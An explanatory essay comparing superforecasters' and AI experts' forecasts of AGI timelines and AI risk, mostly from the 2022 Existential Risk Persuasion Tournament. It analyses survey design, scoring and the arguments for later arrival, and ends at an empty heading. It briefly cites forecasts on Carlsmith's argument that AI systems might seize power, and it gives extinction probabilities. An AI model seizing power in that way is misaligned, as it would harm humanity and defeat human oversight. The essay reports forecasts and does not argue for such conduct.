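# Why superforecasters expected transformative AI later than AI experts did

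## Who are the superforecasters and AI experts, and how were their forecasts collected?

In 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected advanced AI about fourteen years later than the tournament's AI experts did, and thought it far less likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. By spring 2026 the gap in dates had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, and are conditional on its arriving before 2100.

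The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, ran both the 2022 tournament and the 2026 survey. How much weight the superforecasters' and AI experts' dates deserve depends partly on how people joined each group and what FRI asked them.

### How a person becomes a superforecaster

The term "superforecaster" comes from a contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the early 2010s. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether the leadership would change in Russia or Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* puts the scale at four years, 500 questions and more than a million forecasts. The project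 called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters.

Accuracy here means a low Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, which is why tournament organizers like the rule.

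Picking the top 2% of forecasters makes sense only if they have answered enough questions to separate skill from luck. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise a well-funded organiser to start with thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, gives nearly the same figures. People who missed the original contest can build a record on Good Judgment Open, a public website. Each themed set of questions there has a leaderboard that ranks the people forecasting in that set, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

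The Good Judgment Project has a good forecasting record. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that its best methods of pooling forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60%. For the superforecasters themselves, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding that they were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead, but warns that this may not hold for other kinds of question. The project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified access by about 34%. This is weaker evidence against experts than it sounds, because the analysts chose which questions to answer, and nobody knows how often specialists were forecasting in their own subject.

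Superforecasters earned the title on questions about the near future, about two years ahead at most. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave typical examples in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024): who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a country would see protests. No one earned the title by forecasting a technology thirty years out, and the tournament's designers acknowledged this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected the heroes of such an exercise to be "short-range belief updaters" more than long-view visionaries.

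### Who the AI experts were

FRI chose the XPT's experts for their knowledge and experience, not for their forecasting record. It contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI ended up with 80 experts, ranging from well-published AI researchers to graduate students and think-tank generalists. The "AI experts" of 2022 were at most the 32 who specialised in AI. The others specialised in long-run risks in general (15), biological risk (12), nuclear risk (12) and climate (9).

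The full XPT report counts 80 experts among 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, swaps the figures and gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) own tables show 88 superforecasters answering a single question. The drop-out figures also fit only the full report's counts. In total, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all the stages, so 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left early. A reader quotes the same percentages beneath FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

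### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Every participant estimated the chance of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much would be spent on the largest AI training run, and could answer more. Before the tournament, FRI spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

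Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from every field, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts debated each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

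Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and the tournament produced more than five million words. FRI paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Discussion was slow for at least some participants. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, waiting more than a week for feedback, and working with a dozen teammates who were mostly anonymous.

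### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Nobody could check a forecast of "2060" in time to award a prize in 2022, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In its basic form, an organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pays them more the closer they get. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

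This method doesn't obviously draw out forecasters' honest opinions. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win money only if their answers match. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. All three could say zero and win, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect that anyone who did the work would reach her figure. Then they can win only by doing the work too. The method therefore needs some forecasters whom the others trust to be conscientious, which is why it uses people with track records.

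The paper also gives a small model. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to everyone else's average, with weight π, which the prize sets. The best forecast to submit is a weighted average:

*f* = (α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the others' information is as unbiased as her own, her own estimate matches her prediction of their answers, and she reports what she believes. If she thinks they are biased, the two numbers differ. For example, if she believes 2045, expects the others to say 2065, and weights the two equally, her best answer is 2055. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody has reason to expect bias from forecasters with proven records. That is reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price, but less so for AI, where people often do think the other side is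 biased.

The XPT partly got around this by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what others would forecast, which is the only one of the two that can be rewarded quickly. The 2022 design paper calls this pairing "shadowing".

Private knowledge is a related problem, because forecasters have no incentive to use a fact that the other group will miss. Large teams help, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The paper recommends visible contributions to team discussion to discourage laziness, and anonymous membership to discourage collusion between friends.

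Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes on real accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group paid for real accuracy, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the group without an incentive. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on real accuracy on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates. So the method worked over three and a half weeks, on questions whose answers the panel would also soon learn. The experiment could not test whether it works for forecasts about 2060.

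### Medians and the late tail

Most of the dates in this debate are medians. A forecaster's median date is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening, and their 25th percentile is the year by which they give it a 25% chance. The XPT collected the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A group's median date is usually the middle value among its members' medians, so half the members gave a later date.

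A median carries no information about how much probability lies far beyond it. Here are two invented forecasters:

| Chance that AGI has arrived by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2075 | 85% | 60% |
| 2100 | 95% | 70% |

A and B both have a median of 2050, but their late tails, meaning the probability that AGI arrives after a given date or never, are very different. For 2100, the late tail is 5% for A and 30% for B. A funder considering a research programme that succeeds only if AGI takes until after 2075 would see a 15% chance of success in A's forecast and 40% in B's.

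The wording of the question can even reverse which forecaster gives the earlier date. Suppose a survey asks both for a median date *assuming* AGI arrives before 2100. By linear interpolation between the rows of the table, A would answer about 2049 and B about 2041. B's date is earlier, although B gives six times the probability that A does to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The 2026 medians of 2047 and 2050 both carry this assumption, unlike the 2022 medians.

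### What the forecasters were dating

The studies also asked different questions. In the XPT, "advanced AI" meant a system with a long list of specified capabilities, and the medians were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. Another XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Samotsvety (2023), a small forecasting group, defined AGI as a system that can pass for a human when judges who are seriously trying to identify the machine compare it with a top-5% human who can consult experts.

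In 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk worked together to find what divided them and what evidence would change their minds. FRI asked them about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains.

The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. To count as AGI in LEAP, a system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so panelists are partly forecasting each other's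 opinions.

"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some studies use a year in which world output grows by more than 15% as the threshold. The XPT's superforecasters expected very capable AI fairly soon but doubted that growth would ever be that fast. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, they gave a 2% to 3% chance to such a year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. The superforecasters' 2060 date is for a set of capabilities, so it doesn't mean they expected an economic upheaval by then.

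## How far apart were the two groups in 2022?

The XPT had two questions about when very capable AI would arrive. For one, participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. For the other, they gave the year in which a system with specified abilities would first appear. These are the median answers, as Hadshar reports them:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
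|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 85% |
| *People answering* | *27–32* | *5* | *12–15* |
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2100 | 2029–2097 |
| *People answering* | *32–34* | *9* | *23–24* |

"All experts" also includes the specialists in nuclear, biological, climate and general long-run risk. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their median is one person's answer, but the larger group gave nearly the same figures for 2050 and 2100.

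To count as "advanced AI", a single, publicly known system had to meet four criteria:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human
- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise
- do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

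These all test ability, so the system doesn't have to be cheap, on sale, or able to hold a job. Superforecasters seem to have thought advanced AI would be easier to achieve than Bostrom's AGI. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers on the Bostrom question crosses 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. The AI experts' line crosses 50% in about 2055. So the gap between the groups was 14 years on the advanced AI question and about 22 on the Bostrom question.

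### The late tails

For the Bostrom question, the late tail is 100% minus the figure in the table. For advanced AI, the 90% interval runs from a group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th percentile, so the AI experts' tail after 2100 is 5%. The other three advanced-AI figures below are linear interpolations between the percentiles.

| Chance of arrival after the date, or never | Superforecasters | AI experts |
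|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI, after 2050 | 79.5% | 54% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, after 2100 | 25.2% | 13% |
| Advanced AI, after 2050 | about 68% | about 47% |
| Advanced AI, after 2100 | about 20% | 5% |

The superforecasters' 20% is the least certain of these figures. Their median is 2060 and their interval ends in 2120, so the true figure could be anywhere between 5% and 50%. If their distribution thins out towards its end, the figure would be below 20%.

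Much of the disagreement was about the years before 2050. The two groups look fairly similar if we assume that Bostrom has not affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists. The chance that he will do so by 2100 is then (74.8 − 20.5) / 79.5 = 68% on the superforecasters' figures and (87 − 46) / 54 = 76% on the AI experts' figures.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Superforecasters did move closer to each other. The standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the AI experts' tripled, though with only five experts, one or two changing their minds could cause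 that.

Both groups' dates for advanced AI, 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, were later than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. When the XPT closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weaker definition of AGI than the XPT's advanced AI, and 2040 for a stronger one. But the superforecasters' date was not unusual for 2022. Hadshar cites surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2017 to 2019 with medians between 2060 and 2068, although those researchers were predicting when machines would outperform humans at every task, which is a harder test.

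The gap was similar or smaller on other questions about what AI would be able to do. AI experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups differed little or not at all on how well AI would score in 2030 on three standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger takes these forecasts as broad agreement that AI would progress quickly. That is fair if the alternative view is that advanced AI is centuries away, but a gap of 12 or 14 years still matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to be ready by 2045.

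### How the wording changes the gap

FRI surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the tournament, this time without teams or incentives for accuracy. It asked directly for the probability of AGI by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly. It also asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning that world output grows by more than 15% in a year.

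| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070 (straight line between 2050 and 2100) | about 42% | about 62% | about 61% |
| AGI by 2070, survey | 13% (78 people) | 20% (23) | 25% (59) |
| Growth above 15% by 2070, survey | 3.8% (78) | 15% (23) | 16% (58) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, survey | 3% (78) | 5% (23) | 10% (58) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, tournament answers of people who also took the survey | 2.75% (34) | 25% (5) | 16.9% (10) |

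When asked directly, both groups thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2070, with probabilities of 87% and 80%. A funder whose project is worthwhile only if AGI takes that long would have received similar answers from either group. On the Bostrom question, the probabilities were about 58% and 38%, a gap that might well lead to different decisions.

Changing the question shifted each group's answer by more than the gap between the groups. Superforecasters dropped from about 42% to 13%, and AI experts from about 62% to 20%. Some of the drop is reasonable, because a philosopher might declare that AGI exists long before AI can cheaply replace all human labour. Different people also answered the two questions. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while the survey was open, but if anything that should have pushed the answers up.

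Other answers are harder to excuse because they are inconsistent. A year of 15% growth by 2070 would also be a year of 15% growth by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Yet the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, and the superforecasters' was 3.8% and 3%. If everyone had been consistent, the medians would have been too, so at least one person in each group must have given an impossible pair of answers (assuming that the same people answered both questions). If half of the AI experts thought explosive growth fairly likely and half thought it very unlikely, one inconsistent person in the middle would be enough to reverse the medians. Or people may have reacted to the label "transformative AI" on the 2070 question and paid less attention to the definition.

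Karger describes the growth forecasts as one of the places where the groups disagreed most, but the 25% chance of explosive growth by 2100 that AI experts gave in the tournament came from five people. In the survey, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%, against 3% for superforecasters. Quoting 25% against 3% as the gap in economic expectations leaves out that it nearly vanished when more AI experts answered.

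FRI also asked participants whether they agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, although only 26% had given AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more. For experts of all kinds, the figures were 61% and 36%. In both groups, the gap between the two questions is too large to be explained by the two extra years.

As a further check, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the participants' forecasts of what drives AI progress into a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with biological quantities. The model then calculates when someone could afford that much, given hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and how much developers will spend. With superforecasters'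 figures for those three inputs and Cotra's for everything else, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The experts' figures lead to similar results.

Hadshar repeats the exercise in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, using a model from the research group Epoch. The model uses trends in how AI systems improve with scale to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI. It gives a 53% chance of reaching that point by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs and 65% with those of all experts. The implied median dates, 2065 and 2052, are 13 years apart, close to the gap on advanced AI. When FRI asked the two groups directly, they gave 3.75% and 16%. The groups are about 12 percentage points apart either way, but the model's figures are about 49 points higher.

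The figures of 35% and 53% can't be taken as superforecasters' actual beliefs, because FRI thought they would probably reject some of Cotra's assumptions, and because the models and the survey concern different events. Cotra defines transformative AI as software with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which needn't mean 15% growth in a single year. A superforecaster could accept every trend in computing and still doubt that enough computation would produce transformative AI, or that transformative AI would produce explosive growth.

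Answers also varied between groups of superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a 2023 project in which superforecasters assessed each step of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seize power. They gave an 80% chance that the advanced, goal-directed systems in the argument would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. That is a much lower bar than cheap AI that can replace all human labour, so the estimate doesn't contradict the XPT survey's 13%, but no single number can summarise what superforecasters think about AI by 2070.

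### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Many more people answered the questions about risk, because everyone in the XPT had to. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians for AI as the cause, from Hadshar's account of the XPT's risk forecasts, were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
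|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction by then is about eight times as high. The extinction ratio is even larger for earlier dates, at 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. This pattern would fit superforecasters expecting the danger to come later, but ratios between such tiny probabilities are weak evidence. Karger told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so all of these numbers could be too high or too low.

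The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The results are fairly close, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts.

The experts were no more pessimistic than the superforecasters about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Karger points out that forecasters can draw on the historical record for those risks but not for AI. The groups disagreed about nuclear war, with nuclear experts giving a 0.5% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 and superforecasters giving 0.07%.

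The superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than any other threat they assessed, but they considered nuclear war more likely to cause a catastrophe (4%, against 2.13% for AI). When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### How much of the risk gap comes from timelines?

If superforecasters expected AGI later, they had a reason to expect less harm from it by 2100. The post-tournament survey provides a way to estimate how much difference this made, because FRI also asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters said 1% and AI experts said 6%.

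A person's total risk has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if no AGI by 2070)

FRI did not ask for the last of these probabilities, but the others imply it. The totals here are lower than in the previous table because they cover only people who answered the survey.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
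| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Product of these two | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Total risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Remainder | 0.095% | 0.8% |
| Implied risk if no AGI by 2070 | about 0.11% | 1% |

If the superforecasters had the AI experts' timelines and nothing else changed, their total would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29% (0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%). This would close less than 4% of the gap between the groups.

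If the superforecasters instead kept their own timelines but adopted the AI experts' views of the danger, their total would be 0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1%, or 1.65%, which closes about 80% of the gap. Timelines would then account for the remaining 20%, because an earlier date adds more risk for someone who already thinks AGI is dangerous. So timelines explain between 4% and 20% of the gap, depending on which estimate changes first. Even if superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their answer would have been 1%, half the AI experts' total.

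The XPT report reached a similar conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes its judgement that superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which progress slows. The report's evidence was that their extinction forecast rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. But the 0.38% is the median for all superforecasters, while the 1% comes only from those who took the survey. Among that smaller group the forecast rose from 0.225% to 1%, so assuming AGI made more difference than the report suggests, but still left them far below the AI experts' 6%.

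This arithmetic treats each group's medians as if one person held them all, but the product of medians generally isn't the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 5%, 13% and 60%, and the risk from it, in some order, at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The medians are 13% and 1%, and their product is 0.13%. The median of the three forecasters' own products depends on who gave which answer. It is 0.06% if the forecasters who said 5%, 13% and 60% put the risk at 1%, 10% and 0.1% respectively, and 0.5% if they put it at 10%, 0.1% and 1%. We would need the individual answers to know which case is closer to the truth. The AI experts' figures also come from only 21 to 23 people.

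The conditional question may also have captured risks other than AI. In the tournament, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI. In the survey, it asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause, so some may have included nuclear war and pandemics. The median answers were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, exactly what each group gave in the tournament for extinction by 2100 from *all* causes. That match is suspicious, though it could be a coincidence. If it isn't, both numbers overstate the risk from AI, and timelines explain even less of the gap than the calculation suggests.

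A more serious objection is that "AGI by 2070" is a crude measure of timing. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 is allowing 65 years for things to go wrong before 2100, while someone who expects it in 2065 is allowing 35, so their answers to the conditional question would differ partly because of those dates. The survey has some evidence of this. When FRI moved the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% and the AI experts' from 6% to 7%, which cut the ratio between them from six to a little over two. Superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to take longer to develop after AGI arrived, and a median date for AGI doesn't capture that disagreement about timing.

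The groups may also have been imagining AI with different levels of capability. Astral Codex Ten argues that most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so the disagreement was about what would happen afterwards. It guesses that superforecasters were evenly split on whether AGI would lead to superintelligence, which could explain their lower estimate of catastrophe even if they were no more optimistic about making AI safe. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought that roughly half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful it would become. The XPT had no question about whether or when superintelligence would arrive, so its forecasts can't test either guess.

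## What reasons did forecasters give for later or earlier arrival?

Every XPT team wrote a summary of the arguments its members had made on each question, and Hadshar collects those about when advanced AI would arrive. The summaries rarely identify who made an argument, so we can't neatly separate the superforecasters' reasons from the AI experts'. The summaries do show what the teams thought the arrival date depended on.

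Arguments for late arrival based on how fast AI normally progresses push the whole forecast back, including the median, while those based on an unlikely event that would halt progress for decades mostly add to the late tail. Forecaster A from the invented example above has a median of 2050 and a 5% late tail after 2100. Suppose A decides there is a 10% chance of a war or ban that stops AI development for good, and changes nothing else. A's probability of arrival by any given year then falls by a tenth. The late tail almost triples, to 14.5%, but the median moves only four years, to 2054.

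### Would scaling be enough?

Scaling means improving AI systems by training larger models on more data with more computation. By 2022, researchers had found that performance improved along fairly regular curves, which they called scaling laws. Several XPT teams cited experts who expected the gains from scaling to run out and thought AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough. One team pointed out that earlier methods had also improved quickly until they reached their limits, and that nobody on the steep part of an S-shaped curve can tell where it will flatten. Others worried about a lack of data, because most human behaviour has never been digitised. If correct, these arguments support a later median forecast.

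Supporters of early dates replied with the "scaling hypothesis", the view that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. One team's more modest argument is harder to answer. The team thought some bottlenecks would probably remain even with more computation and data, but researchers wouldn't have to overcome all of them for AGI to arrive this century.

Scaling has not stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

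But that acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning models", which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. A sceptic from 2022 could fairly call this one of the missing ideas, but it arrived about two years after the tournament, so waiting for it caused little delay. The case for a later median assumed that breakthroughs would be both necessary and slow to arrive, and the teams said much less about why they would be slow.

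### Had past predictions been too early or too late?

Teams on both sides cited the record of earlier forecasts. Those expecting late arrival pointed to about 75 years of optimism about AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, many of which had failed. Those expecting early arrival replied that AI had recently been passing specific milestones sooner than experts predicted. One team said its members disagreed because some projected from the models of the previous year or two, and others from the whole history of the field.

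Every prediction that AGI would arrive by 2022 was wrong, but those predictions would have been wrong whether AGI was then five years away or fifty. The failures are a good reason to distrust the people who made those predictions, but they don't help much in choosing between 2040 and 2070 as the arrival date.

Short-range predictions about particular abilities are more informative because some come true and some don't. Since 2022, the errors have mostly been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups in the XPT underestimated progress on benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This should move the median forecast earlier. It should affect the late tail less, because AI could improve quickly on tests and still face an obstacle that the tests don't measure.

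### Could spending keep growing?

One team extrapolated a trend from 2018 and found that the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' budgets, so it concluded that growth in training costs had to slow. Other teams noted that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million and that Meta and Google were cutting costs. Some forecasters replied that they expected spending to rise as AI earned more money, driven by competition between rich companies or by a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

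The replies have proved more accurate so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. These company totals cover far more than one training run, but they are strong evidence against the idea that investors were about to lose interest.

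The premise that such growth can't last is still true. Anthropic's latest quarter works out at almost $40 billion a year, and three more years of quadrupling would bring that to about $2.5 trillion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also think it unclear whether computing can keep growing at its current rate through 2030. In their model, investment in computing helps researchers discover better algorithms, so a slowdown in that investment would slow algorithmic progress too.

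The spending argument therefore turned out to be a poor reason to expect slow progress in the 2020s, but it is still a decent reason to put substantial probability on AGI arriving much later. If rapidly growing budgets haven't produced AGI by the early 2030s and then level off, each later year should have a lower chance of producing it than a simple extrapolation would suggest.

### Did one system have to do everything?

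Several forecasters thought one system would take much longer to meet all four of the XPT's criteria for advanced AI than to meet any one of them. How much longer depends on whether the same advance would let a system meet all four. A system with an 80% chance of meeting each criterion by some date has a 41% chance of meeting all four if the criteria are independent (0.8^4), and an 80% chance if meeting any one means meeting them all.

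One team replied that DeepMind's Gato, a single model trained on many unrelated tasks, had already shown that a unified system was possible. Later developments favour this reply. Each of the leading language models now answers expert questions and writes software, and companies did not have to solve those problems separately and then combine the solutions.

Teams also noted that companies might not bother to train a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game among the four criteria, or that researchers might choose another game. That would delay the question's resolution without making AI any less capable, so it is irrelevant to a planner who cares about AI's effects. It probably explains little of the superforecasters' caution, because their answers to the question about Bostrom affirming AGI, which had no such list of criteria, implied an even later date.

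### Wars, bans and catastrophes

Teams also listed outside events that could interrupt progress: war, legislation prompted by fear of AI, a pandemic or other disaster, and attacks on AI systems through sabotage or poisoned training data. One team borrowed an argument from Bostrom that we may be living in a simulation whose operators would prevent us from building AGI. These possibilities mainly affect the chance of a very late arrival, unless a forecaster thinks them likely.

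Catastrophes can't account for most of that tail, however. One team gave "never" as its latest date because it put the chance of human extinction coming first above 5%. But even if extinction (1% by 2100, on the superforecasters' median) and nuclear catastrophe (4%) always prevented AGI for the rest of the century, they would explain at most about five points of the superforecasters' 25% late tail on the Bostrom question. The rest must come mostly from doubts about the technology or about whether Bostrom would say AGI had arrived.

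Some forecasters in the tournament replied that war might speed up AI by starting an arms race. Neither war nor law has stopped the field since then, but deliberate restraint has become more practical. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw drawbacks in Pachocki's main one. Limits that companies lift once they meet a safety condition might delay AGI by months or years, but it would take something closer to a permanent ban to greatly change the probability that AGI arrives after 2075.

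### Deferring to people who had studied the question

Some teams recommended giving weight to people who had spent a long time studying AI timelines, most of whom expected AI sooner. They cited Cotra, Metaculus, and Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy at the time. They also cited Kurzweil, but other teams used him as the standard example of a failed forecaster.

Forecasters usually replied that people in a field tend to be too optimistic about how fast it will move. There is also a selection problem, since someone who expects AGI in 20 years has more reason to study it than someone who expects it in 200. Karnofsky's figures also drew partly on Cotra's model, so a team that counted both authorities counted some of the evidence twice.

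Karnofsky's figures weren't especially early either. He gave a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was also 2060, and his remaining 33% chance of no arrival by 2100 was higher than theirs on either XPT question. He was forecasting transformative AI, which is a harder target, but a forecaster who deferred to him would have had no reason to dismiss late arrival.

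Teams also cited the fact that other forecasts were moving earlier. Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within months. One team added that the timeline in AI Impacts' survey of researchers had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, as the median fell from 45 years away to 37 in 2022. But six of those eight years were just the time that had passed between the surveys, and the predicted date moved only from 2061 to 2059. The survey therefore gave much less support for an earlier median than the team's description suggests.

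Cotra moved her median forecast further, from 2050 as of 2020 to 2040 as of 2022. Her model was the most detailed forecast the teams cited, and the XPT happened to include questions about several of its inputs.

### How Cotra's model works

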